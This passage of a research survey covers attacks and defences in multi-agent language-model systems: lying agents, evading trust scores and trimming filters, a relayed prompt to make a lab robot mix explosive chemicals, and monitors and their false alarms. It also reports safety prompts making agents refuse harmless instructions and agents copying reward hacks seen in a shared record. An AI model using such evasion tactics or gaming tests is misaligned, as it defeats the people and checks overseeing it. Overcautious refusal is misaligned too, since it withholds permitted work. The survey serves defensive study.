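There are two reasons to discount these figures. Discussions usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast that nothing changes after round 7 might also do well, and Abedini and colleagues report no such comparison. The prompts also told agents roughly how far to move, so agents that follow them will look as if they are averaging. Highly agreeable agents, for example, had to shift 70% to 80% of the way towards a peer who gave any reasoning.

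*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) also reports a mostly good fit, with Mistral Large fitting worst. The prompt mentioned the agents' initial beliefs only in the runs meant to match the Friedkin–Johnsen model. In the other runs, the agents followed plain averaging almost perfectly. Stubbornness may therefore depend more on the prompt than on the language model.

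*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. The researchers assigned opinions on climate change, vaccines and gun control to 30 agents and compared how well several equations predicted the opinions in the agents' posts. The Friedkin–Johnsen model predicted no better than plain averaging. The weight on an agent's starting belief never exceeded 0.04, even though the prompts kept repeating it. Adding a pull towards a single opinion, the same for all agents, cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. That opinion varied with the language model and the topic.

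The two findings may be compatible. In Abedini and colleagues' quizzes, an honest agent's starting belief is the model's own first answer, so a pull towards the starting belief looks the same as a pull towards the model's favoured opinion. Probine and colleagues separated the two by assigning starting opinions at random. If they are right, an honest agent has little protection when its assigned role conflicts with the model's favoured opinion, and an attacker who promotes that opinion is helped by the model's existing pull towards it. The weight on neighbours also varied widely, from 0.004 for Llama 3.1 on gun control, where a stubborn neighbour would hardly matter, to 0.17 for Qwen3 on vaccines.

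Anchoring can still help when a designer builds it in. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) stores each agent's belief as a number outside the language model. The models slightly distorted these beliefs when passing them on as text. Agents that simply averaged beliefs accumulated the distortions and became confidently wrong, while agents anchored to their starting beliefs stayed close to the correct value.

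### Learning whom to trust

Abedini and colleagues' main defence, which has three versions, adjusts the weight $w_{ij}$ according to each agent's record. It assumes that the system has an owner with some questions whose answers are known, although they first describe an open network without a central authority. The owner checks only the first answer each agent gives, before any discussion, so that an honest agent does not lose trust because others misled it.

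- **Warm-up** gives every agent ten test questions and sets its trust to the square of its accuracy. An agent with 80% right gets 0.64. The score then stays fixed.
- **Sparse** starts every agent at 0.5 and updates the scores on a random fifth of the real questions.
- **Warm-up and sparse** sets the scores with test questions and then keeps updating them.

For each checked question, let $c$ be 1 if the agent's first answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The software updates a running average $m$ of recent errors and then the trust score $W$, which it keeps between 0 and 1:

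$$m \leftarrow 0.8\,m + 0.2\,(c - W), \qquad W \leftarrow W + 0.4\,m$$

An agent that starts with a trust score of 0.5 and always answers wrongly falls to 0.46 after one check, 0.30 after three and zero after seven. If one question in five is checked, reaching zero takes about 35 questions. The averaging protects honest agents from losing much trust over one mistake, but it also gives an attacker time to act before its score reaches zero.

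The software writes each sender's score next to its message. The prompt tells the agents to rank their peers by trust and follow the most trusted ones, even when the majority disagrees. The defence therefore works only as well as the model follows this instruction.

The table gives attack success for a very stubborn and persuasive attacker, averaged over the three positions and both sets of questions. The adaptive attacker recognises the warm-up questions and answers them correctly, then starts to lie.

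| Model | No defence | Sparse | Warm-up | Warm-up, adaptive attacker | Warm-up and sparse, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Warm-up made all five models harder to mislead when the attacker always lied. Sparse updating did the same for four models but made MiniMax-M2.5 easier to mislead, although Abedini and colleagues write that it reduced the attacker's success for every model.

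Against the adaptive attacker, fixed trust was far worse than no defence. The attacker earned a perfect score, and honest agents were then prompted to follow it. Continued updates reduced the harm considerably, but three of the five models were still misled more often than with no defence. Under the update rule, an attacker that starts with a score of 1 still has 0.42 after four checks, or about 20 questions. Abedini and colleagues call this attack a worst case, because a real attacker might not know which questions belong to the warm-up.

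### Where a good record misleads

In all three versions, the owner scores only first answers, so an attacker could answer correctly at first and argue for a wrong answer once the discussion starts. It would keep full trust however many questions the owner checked. The experiments did not test this attack. Scoring what agents say later would catch the attacker, but would also penalise honest agents it had persuaded.

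Several attackers with good records can do more damage than one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, give the example of ten agents solving a geometry problem, where three trusted liars can outvote seven honest agents if their combined weight is larger. If a system added up votes using squared accuracy, as in the warm-up, three attackers with perfect records would win whenever the seven honest agents had an accuracy below about 65%. (Voting rules that tolerate some liars are a separate defence.)

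Zhang and colleagues therefore also judge the current answer, partly with a small language model that estimates whether it is correct. Under attack, the method reached 62.0% accuracy on competition mathematics, against 54.4% for the best alternative. Its lead was almost as large without an attack (66.8% to 59.3%), so most of the gain probably came from choosing better answers in general. On programming tasks where attackers first built a reputation, the method beat the best alternative in five of eight cases, by one to three percentage points, and lost in one.

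*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) likewise found that outside verification reduced the rate of false content more than trust weighting did. The rate was 11.8% with no defence, 9.7% with trust weighting, 8.9% with outside verification and 8.3% with both.

Another response is to make trust slow to gain and quick to lose. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, do this for teams of agents that write code, in which some agents behave well until a trigger appears. Trust is the weighted share of an agent's actions that other agents have judged safe, and an unsafe action counts many times as much as a safe one. If it counts ten times as much, an agent with 20 safe actions and one unsafe action has a trust of 20/30, or 0.67, and needs 70 more safe actions to reach 0.9. When trust falls below a threshold such as 0.3, the software cuts the agent off and replaces it with a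 copy that has no memory. Li and colleagues report that the system blocked more than 86% of attacks.

A heavy penalty does not stop an attacker that limits how often it lies. With the penalty of ten, an agent can misbehave in 18% of its actions and keep its trust above 0.3, even if the other agents notice every case. The penalty also applies to honest agents that the judges wrongly accuse. Five false alarms after 20 safe actions would lower an agent's trust to 0.29 and get it replaced.

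An honest dissenter faces a similar risk if trust depends on agreement with the group. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) examined debates that ended in a two-to-one split and found that the lone agent was right in 25.5% of them. A system that rewarded agreement would reduce trust in those agents even though they were right. Basing trust on questions with known answers avoids this, because dissenters gain trust when they are right, but it works only if the test questions resemble the real ones. For example, an agent that knows a lot about medicine but little about software would lose influence over medical questions after a warm-up test on software tools.

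Simulated societies rarely debate questions with correct answers. If 25 residents debate whether to build a park, there is no correct opinion to score them against. The owner could score them on factual questions instead, but that would give well-informed residents, including any well-informed attacker, more influence over the debate than they would have in the society under study.

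## Combining agents' answers when some agents lie

A system can limit the damage from lying agents by how it combines answers, even without a record of which agents have been right before. Suppose eight honest agents estimate a number as 46, 48, 49, 50, 50, 51, 52 and 54, and some attackers answer 100. The trimmed mean below drops the two highest and two lowest answers and averages the rest.

| Rule | No attackers | Two attackers | Three attackers | Eight attackers |
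|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50 | 60 | 63.6 | 75 |
| Median | 50 | 50.5 | 51 | 77 |
| Trimmed mean | 50 | 51 | 58 | 75.5 |

A single attacker can move the mean any distance by giving a large enough number. The median stays within the range of the honest answers as long as honest agents are in the majority. The trimmed mean stays within that range as long as there are no more attackers than answers dropped from each end, which is why a third attacker moves it to 58.

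Both rules limit an attacker's influence but do not remove it. Two attackers who answer 54 instead of 100 also produce a trimmed mean of 51, and neither stands out from the honest agents.

Names and yes-or-no answers have no middle value, so systems usually combine them by majority vote. If two of ten agents are attackers, a false answer needs votes from four honest agents to win a majority, so the vote's safety depends on the honest agents' judgement.

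### The Byzantine bound

These rules assume that someone trustworthy collects the answers. Without a collector, each agent has to work out the result for itself, and a liar can tell different agents different things. Computer scientists call such a participant Byzantine, after a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, proved that if messages are unsigned, an algorithm can guarantee agreement only if more than two thirds of the participants are loyal. To tolerate $f$ liars, a group therefore needs

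$$n \ge 3f + 1$$

participants. A town of 25 could tolerate eight liars, and a town of 24 only seven.

Three participants cannot reliably agree if even one of them may be lying. Suppose A sends an order to B and C, who then tell each other what they heard. B heard "attack" from A, but C reports that A said "retreat". Either A gave them different orders or C is lying, and B cannot tell which. B has to obey A in case A is honest. But if A lied and did tell C to retreat, C reasons the same way and retreats, so the two honest participants act differently. With a fourth participant, there is another report to compare, and the honest participants can follow the majority.

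The bound assumes that messages arrive on time, that recipients know who sent them and that the set of participants is fixed. An attacker who can add false participants can therefore exceed it. Lamport and colleagues showed that agreement is possible with any number of traitors if participants sign their messages so that nobody can forge or alter them.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, cite a further condition for tolerating $f$ liars when not all agents are directly connected: splitting the network must require removing more than $2f$ agents. In the regular network that Passaro and colleagues used for the naming game, removing an agent's four neighbours cuts that agent off. No algorithm could therefore guarantee agreement there against more than one liar, even among 10,000 agents.

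Anand and Pappas also stress that the theorem shows only that a suitable algorithm exists, not that agents who simply talk to one another will behave like that algorithm.

### Language-model agents that cannot agree

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether agents can agree on a number. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round it proposes a number, explains its choice to everyone and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all honest agents then hold the same number and one of them started with it. No agent has a reason to prefer any particular number.

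Ordinary software could solve the game in one round. Every agent sees the same list of proposals, so they could all adopt the median (the lower of the two middle values if the number of agents is even).

The language models often failed to reach valid agreement, even without liars. *Can AI Agents Agree?* reports that they succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 such runs, with groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller of the two models, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16.

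Some of the prompts warned that liars might be present. When there were no liars, removing this warning raised the larger model's success rate from 59.1% to 75.4%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four liars to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. The liars could propose and argue for anything, but every agent saw the same messages, so the liars could not tell different agents different things, which is the trick behind the Byzantine bound. Valid agreement still collapsed quickly. The groups mostly ran out of time without agreeing, and rarely settled on a wrong number.

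The stopping rule may have contributed. With four liars there are 12 agents, and eight must vote to stop before the game ends. If the liars all vote to continue, a single hesitant honest agent can keep the game going.

A run that times out is less dangerous for a researcher than one that ends on the attacker's number, because the failure is obvious. But a timeout is still a success for an attacker who only wants to prevent a result. Both models are small and from the same family, so the percentages are weak evidence about current leading models.

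### Trimming the proposals between rounds

Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents on Llama 3.2 3B, an even smaller model, and counted it as a success if all the honest agents agreed on any number. When software removed the highest and lowest of the latest proposals before each agent read them, as many from each end as there were liars, agreement rose to about 100%. With six liars and no filter, the agents never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

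A defender seldom knows how many liars there are, so the researchers also had the software always remove six proposals from each end. With four liars, agreement rose from 20% to 100% over ten runs. With no liars, it rose from 60% to 100%.

That last result suggests that the filter not only removes lies but also makes agents converge. When it drops six proposals from each end of a list of 15, agents all read the same two or three similar numbers and are almost certain to converge. The liars were also easy to filter out, because their prompts told them to push towards the ends of the range and didn't mention the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that liars who stayed within the honest range could evade it.

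### Weighting votes by confidence

Trimming works on numbers, but many questions have answers that cannot be put in order. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) weights such answers by confidence. Each agent gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and switches to a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The system then picks the answer with the highest average confidence.

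In tests on groups of seven agents, six of them faulty, where all the agents could talk to each other, average accuracy rose from 70% to 90% on school mathematics but only from 26% to 30% on a safety task. Another version of the method estimates confidence from the model's internal activations instead of asking the model for it, and raised accuracy from 14% to 100% on both tasks.

Each of these figures is based on ten questions, chosen by the researchers because strong models do well on them and weak ones do badly. The 70% also shows that the six faulty agents were not really lying, since otherwise at most one agent in seven (14%) could have been right at the start. The version that reads activations did face six wrong agents, but it needs access to the internals of every agent, including the attacker's.

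Relying on agents' self-reported confidence fails when an attacker exaggerates. If four honest agents give the right answer with confidence 0.9 and one liar gives a wrong answer with confidence 1, the honest agents switch to the liar's answer. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested this attack on groups of seven agents. They compared Zheng and colleagues' method with one of their own. In the new method, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself, discards up to three that score below its own answer, and uses the rest to revise its answer.

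| Task | Liars | Majority right, self-reported confidence | Majority right, agents score each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 | 1 | 43% | 80% |
| AIME 2025 competition, two Qwen3 models | 1 | 0% | 77% |
| HMMT 2025 competition, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 10% | 93% |

The last row also shows that discussion can have drawbacks. All four honest GPT-5.6 Sol agents solved every problem before they exchanged any messages. They were a majority of the seven agents, so a plain vote on the first answers would have been right 100% of the time. It would also have needed only seven language-model calls per problem, while the new method needs 91 over six rounds.

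Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of lying, in groups of at most nine agents. Their method also depends on agents that can recognise a correct answer, so, like trust scores, it does not suit debates about matters of opinion.

### When honest agents make the same mistake

The classical argument for majority voting, Condorcet's jury theorem, assumes that voters err independently. If 25 agents are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they all make the same errors.

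Agents that share a model tend to make the same errors. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models approving or rejecting factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. They estimated the correlation between the hidden scores behind the votes, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. For repeated votes by one model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean 0.84, and taking the majority of three such votes brought almost no improvement. For open models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.6.

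Li and Hai show that correlated errors leave a majority with a minimum error rate, however many agents vote. If one agent is right with probability $p$ and the correlation is $\rho$, the minimum in their simplest model is

$$\varepsilon_\infty = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For agents that are right 80% of the time, it works out as follows.

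| Correlation $\rho$ | Error of an unlimited number of voters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 0.6 (different families) | 14% |
| 0.84 (one model, mean) | 18% |
| 1 (one model, median) | 20% |

The problem can also be expressed as the number of independent voters a group is equivalent to. *Odds Law* (2026) gives this number as $n/(1+(n-1)\gamma)$, where $n$ is the number of voters and $\gamma$ is the correlation between their votes. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.96 between the errors of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models that gave trading signals, which made the three equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as one model alone. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right 64.9% of the time.

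Mixing models from different makers helps less than one might expect, because the models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, so this problem may grow as models improve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a rate of 87%. In that study, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

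The security of the group depends on how often honest agents make the same mistake, as well as on how many agents lie. If a shared model gives most honest agents the same wrong answer, the group fails even with no liars, and an aggregation rule that removes outliers may remove the agents that were right. An attacker who finds a question the model gets wrong can exploit this without controlling any agents.

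### Misleading a group through one known agent

Shared models also let an attacker study one agent and use what they learn against many. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* measured how well an attacker can mislead a group while knowing about only one of its agents. The attacker has the weights of that agent's model and prepares a text input that misleads it. The agents then discuss the question. Groups of two have to agree, and larger groups take a majority vote. The tests covered nine models and seven tasks. In the main task, the agents judged whether a request was harmful, and the attack succeeded if the group called a harmful request safe.

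The next table gives success rates when the known agent ran on Qwen2 and all the others on Llama 3.

| Agents in the group | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 2 | 96.5% |
| 3 | 64.6% |
| 6 | 35.4% |
| 21 | 13.9% |
| 101 | 9.4% |

One vote cannot decide the answer of a group of 101 agents on its own, so in the runs where the attack worked, at least 50 agents that the attacker knew nothing about must also have given the wrong answer.

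Attacks succeed less often in larger groups only if the model the attacker knows makes up a smaller share of the agents. When *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* kept that share at one third by adding copies of the models already present, the attack success rate rose from 57.5% with three agents to 72.5% with fifteen.

With six agents on six different models, the attack succeeded 13.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for the group of one Qwen2 and five Llama 3 agents. Variety may not fully explain the difference, because some models were harder to mislead. In groups of two, the attack succeeded only 7.6% of the time against Qwen2 with Vicuna.

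An attacker who knew one of the two agents did nearly as well as one who knew both. Against Qwen2 and Llama 2, the attack succeeded 57.6% of the time when the attacker knew only Qwen2 and 62.2% when the attacker knew both. Against two other pairs, where the attacker knew neither agent, it succeeded 4% to 6% of the time. Keeping most of a group secret therefore gives an operator little protection if one agent runs on a public model.

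The two defences tested were weak. Asking agents to check their own answers before the discussion lowered the attack success rate against Qwen2 and Llama 3 from 96.5% to 85.4%, but raised it against Qwen2 and Vicuna from 7.6% to 15%. A filter for improbable text easily detected inputs made by one method but missed nearly all of the more natural-sounding inputs made by another. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and most are small, so the success rates may not hold for newer ones.

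### Minority views and earlier conversations

An outlier in a quiz is usually a mistake or a lie, but in a simulated society it may be the result the researchers are looking for. Suppose 25 residents rate a plan for a new road from 0 to 10. Twenty give it a 7, and the five who would lose their houses give it a 0. The mean is 5.6. Dropping the five highest and five lowest ratings before averaging gives 7, and so does taking the median. Both methods remove the effect of the five residents' objections, just as they would remove the effect of five attackers' false ratings.

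Researchers cannot distinguish the two cases using the ratings alone, but they can publish the result with and without trimming. A gap such as 5.6 versus 7 shows that the outcome depends on a few extreme answers, and researchers can then investigate which agents gave them and why.

A robust count also cannot undo persuasion that happened before the vote. In the run where a stubborn agent argued for the tool petFood, all five honest agents ended up choosing petFood, so a majority vote would have returned it unanimously. *Minority Sentinel* observes that most alternatives to majority voting also work only on the votes and make little use of what happened during the debate. A vote before the discussion would have gone five to one for the right tool, but researchers would have learned nothing from it about how the agents influence one another. Anand and Pappas's filter does act during the discussion,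 but only because its agents exchange numbers. Software can sort proposals of 12, 30 and 49 and drop the extremes, which it could not do with three arguments about a road.

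## Monitoring and isolating agents, and the cost to cooperation

When agents exchange arguments instead of numbers, software can still monitor their messages and cut off agents that look compromised. Defenders can also prepare agents to refuse suspicious requests. Either approach may silence honest agents or make them less willing to work together, so a test of a defence has to measure these harms as well as the attacks it stops.

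### An attack on a simulated laboratory

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured both in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. The agents' task was to find better conditions for growing crystals of certain porous materials. One agent, Atlas, managed the project, and another, Deng, could run code on the laboratory's robot.

Once the agents had processed two messages, the attacker sent one of them, chosen at random, a message meant to make the robot mix chemicals that explode. Peigné and colleagues excluded two agents from the draw: Atlas, whose orders carry authority, and Deng, who would probably have obeyed without passing the message on. An attacker who could pick the target might therefore do more damage than these results suggest.

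In one run, the message went through four agents. Faraday presented the hostile task to Curie as an urgent job for a customer. Curie suspended the current project and told Atlas, Atlas ordered Deng to prepare the robot, and Deng ran the code. By the time the request reached Deng, it was an order from the manager. Each agent had put the request in its own words, so a filter for repeated text would probably have missed it.

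The researchers compared two kinds of defence, each in a passive and an active version, and gave every agent the same one.

- **Safety instructions** in the standing prompt told agents to beware of suspicious messages. The active version also told them to counteract the spread of such messages.
- **Planted memories** gave each agent a false first memory of receiving a hostile request and handling it safely. In the passive version the agent simply refused, and in the active version it also warned the others.

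One of the planted memories was about a request to send the laboratory's microscope to an outside address, and none mentioned explosions. This form of immunisation is in place before the attack, unlike Cowpox's curing image.

To measure cooperation, Peigné and colleagues took 30 agents from clean runs, added a defence, and gave each agent six unusual but harmless instructions. The first figure in each cell of the table is the share of 36 attacked runs that ended without an explosion, and the second is the share of harmless instructions that the agents followed.

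| Model | No defence | Passive instructions | Active instructions | Passive memories | Active memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% / 92% | 72% / 80% | 67% / 88% | 94% / 97% | 81% / 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86% / 64% | 100% / 29% | 100% / 43% | 94% / 64% | 92% / 63% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 81% / 98% | 94% / 68% | 92% / 74% | 78% / 97% | 97% / 97% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 81% / 92% | 100% / 26% | 100% / 17% | 100% / 92% | 94% / 92% |
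| GPT-4o mini | 50% / 92% | 69% / 64% | 81% / 78% | 50% / 91% | 86% / 91% |
| Average of the five | 77% / 88% | 87% / 54% | 88% / 60% | 83% / 88% | 90% / 88% |

In some cases, safety instructions also made agents much less willing to follow harmless instructions. With the August version of GPT-4o, they prevented every explosion, but agents followed only 26% or 17% of the harmless instructions, so counting explosions alone would have made the defence look perfect. Planted memories barely reduced cooperation in any model, perhaps because an example shows an agent what kind of request to refuse more clearly than a general warning does.

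The differences in safety between the defences are less certain. Active memories did best on average, but they prevented only four more explosions than active instructions in 180 runs. Passive memories had no effect with GPT-4o mini. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse with safety instructions than without them, but this could be due to chance, with only 36 runs per cell.

Following odd instructions is also only a rough measure of cooperation. Peigné and colleagues did not check whether the defended laboratory still found good crystals, and they acknowledge that their attacks were simple. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

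Planted memories may work less well in a town like Smallville, where the software gives more weight to recent memories and might not retrieve an old planted one when the attacker arrives. They could also change the society under study, because residents who all remember an attempted theft may trust strangers less.

### Scoring agents by what they say and to whom

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) acts on the connections between agents and leaves their instructions and memories unchanged. Its monitor runs after every round of conversation.

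1. The software draws a graph with a node for each agent and an arrow wherever one agent sends messages to another.
2. It turns what each agent has said into an embedding, and does the same for the messages sent along each arrow.
3. A graph neural network, a model that learns from data arranged in networks, combines each agent's embedding with those of the agents it hears from.
4. The network converts the result into a probability that the agent is under attack.
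5. The software removes the outgoing arrows of suspects for the next round, so they can still read messages but nobody hears them.

If $h_i$ is the list of numbers that describes agent $i$ and $e_{ij}$ describes the messages it exchanged with neighbour $j$, each layer of the network computes

$$h_i^{(l)} = \text{COMB}\left(h_i^{(l-1)},\ \text{AGGR}\{\psi(h_j^{(l-1)}, e_{ij})\}\right)$$

Here $\psi$ merges the numbers representing a neighbour with its messages, AGGR pools the results over all neighbours, and COMB combines the pooled result with the network's existing representation of agent $i$. With two layers, an agent's score also reflects the messages its neighbours receive from their own neighbours. An agent can therefore get a different score for the same sentence, depending on the conversation around it.

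Wang and colleagues trained the network on conversations between GPT-4o mini agents in which the researchers knew which agents were attackers. They then tested it on five models. The next table shows the share of agents that answered wrongly or behaved maliciously after three rounds in randomly connected groups. In the first attack, some agents argued for false answers to common-sense questions. In the second, they passed on malicious instructions hidden in the output of a software tool.

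| Model | False answers, at the start | False answers, no monitor | False answers, monitor | Tool attack, no monitor | Tool attack, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 29% | 54% | 29% | 26% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 44% | 22% | 3% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 54% | 37% | 65% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27% | 41% | 27% | 18% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 76% | 32% | 50% | 27% |

The monitor mostly held the error rate near its starting level against false answers, but did not lower it. Its results against tool attacks were uneven. Claude 3.5 Haiku agents did worse with the monitor than without it in all four network shapes tested, although Wang and colleagues write that the monitor protects effectively in every scenario.

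A monitor trained on eight agents also worked in larger groups without retraining. After three rounds, it reduced the share of misled agents from 26% to 0% in a group of 20, from 51% to 12% in a group of 65, and from 23% to 2% in a group of 80.

Detection figures are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues report that the monitor recognised attackers with an accuracy above 75% in most set-ups with poisoned memories, and above 80% when agents played different roles. They give no separate false-alarm rate, and accuracy cannot replace one, because a monitor that never flags an agent is 99% accurate if 1% of the population is compromised.

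### False alarms in a large population

Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents are compromised. A monitor catches 95% of compromised agents and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, which would be a good result for most of the detectors described here. On average, it flags 9.5 compromised agents and 49.5 of the 990 honest ones, so about five in six of the agents it isolates are honest.

If the monitor runs after every round, as G-Safeguard does, honest agents can be wrongly flagged each time, so their overall risk also grows with the number of checks. The table assumes that errors are independent between checks.

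| Rule | Compromised agents isolated | Honest agents isolated | Share of isolated agents that are compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| Ten checks, any flag isolates for good | 10 | 397 | 2% |
| Two checks, both must flag | 9.0 | 2.5 | 78% |

Requiring two flags would work far better than requiring one if the checks were independent, but real checks seldom are. In Li and Hai's data, repeated votes by one model were hardly better than a single vote, and a second check by the same monitor would probably flag many of the same honest agents. With a single check, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 1% for most of the isolated agents to be guilty.

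Losing 50 honest agents in 1,000 may not matter to a company whose agents are interchangeable. It matters more to a researcher, because a monitor, like a trimmed mean, may remove the dissenters whose influence the study is meant to measure. The harm also depends on the suspect's position in the network. In a star network, cutting the outgoing links of an honest hub leaves every other agent with no incoming messages.

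A flag could instead trigger a closer look. Reading the messages of 59 suspects is much less work than reading those of 1,000 agents. Milder measures, such as rate limits or a temporary quarantine, also do less harm if the suspect is honest.

### Separating attackers from the agents they persuaded

Some false alarms happen because an honest agent starts to sound like an attacker after listening to one. *PropGuard* (2026) shows this in a worked example with eight agents, three of them attackers. A graph neural network gave the attackers a risk score of about 1 throughout. Four of the five honest agents started at 0, rose to between 0.28 and 0.44 after one round, and reached 0.62 to 0.93 after two. A monitor that isolated every agent scoring above 0.5 would have cut off all four.

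*PropGuard* therefore adds a second stage, in which a language model reads the suspicious messages and traces them back to the earliest harmful one from each agent. In the example, it found all three attackers and did not label any honest agent as an attacker, but one example is not enough to establish a false-alarm rate.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-Guard*, treat persuaded agents as a separate category called "infected", though many have simply believed a false argument. In one experiment, they let attackers speak for a single round, then compared a defence that dealt only with the attackers to one that also dealt with infected agents. With the narrower defence, attack success after three rounds was 11% higher for poisoned memories and 30% higher for tool attacks. Isolating the attackers was not enough because the infected agents kept the attack going.

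Their monitor scores each agent twice, once as a possible attacker and once as possibly infected. An agent can only pick up a false claim from an agent whose messages it receives, so the monitor checks these scores against the connections between agents. If an agent looks infected but none of its neighbours look suspicious, the monitor either clears that agent or re-examines the neighbours. The software then replaces each attacker with a copy of the least suspicious agent. Infected agents stay in the network, but a language model removes the malicious content from their replies.

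With GPT-4o mini in randomly connected groups, the share of misled agents after three rounds was as follows.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers, common sense | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| False answers, general knowledge | 41.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| False answers, school mathematics | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Tool attack | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

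INFA-Guard's gains over G-Safeguard are large for tool and memory attacks and small or absent for two of the three question sets. With the larger Qwen3-235B model, another defence, AgentSafe, had a lower attack success rate than INFA-Guard for tool attacks (0.3% compared with 3.7%), although Zhou and colleagues write that their method had the lowest rate in every scenario. In groups of 50 agents, INFA-Guard reduced the share of misled agents from 17.3% to 9.2%.

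Replacing suspected agents preserves the network, which suits a team that solves problems but would suit a simulated town less well. The replacement takes on a neighbouring agent's role and memory, so a false alarm about John Lin, the pharmacist, would remove him and give the town a second copy of one of his neighbours.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, object to isolating agents at all, because isolation comes too late if the suspect has already leaked data and disrupts the group's work, most of all when the suspect is central. Their software leaves every agent connected and screens each message before delivery. It predicts how the message would change every agent's state and compares the prediction with patterns learned from clean runs. If the message looks abnormal, the software blocks it or, when somebody has tampered with a message between two honest agents, asks the sender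 to write it again.

Screening messages has a base-rate problem of its own. Shi and colleagues flag a message if the predicted change to the whole system, or to any one agent, exceeds a threshold calculated from clean runs:

$$\tau = \text{median} + k \cdot 1.4826 \cdot \text{MAD}$$

MAD is the median distance from the median, and $k$ sets the monitor's tolerance. If errors follow a normal distribution and $k$ is 3, a harmless message exceeds the threshold for any given agent 0.135% of the time. The monitor would then raise a false alarm on about 3% of harmless messages in a group of 25, and on about 74% in a population of 1,000 if errors for different agents are independent. They probably aren't, which would lower the figure for the larger population, but a threshold set on a small team still needs checking before use on a large one.

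### Cheating that spreads by example

People monitor agents on the assumption that catching bad behaviour helps to stop it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this assumption in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents (counting an agent once for each round it worked) on six leading models. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

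Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The rules forbade cheating on the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the faulty test's expected output. In most experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

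Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did surprisingly little to stop other agents from copying it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Still, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated, even though the record nearly always showed the rejection too.

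That reviewer detected cheating almost perfectly. The cheating still spread because the rejected code stayed where other agents could read it and learn how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread, which none of the 17 experiments did.

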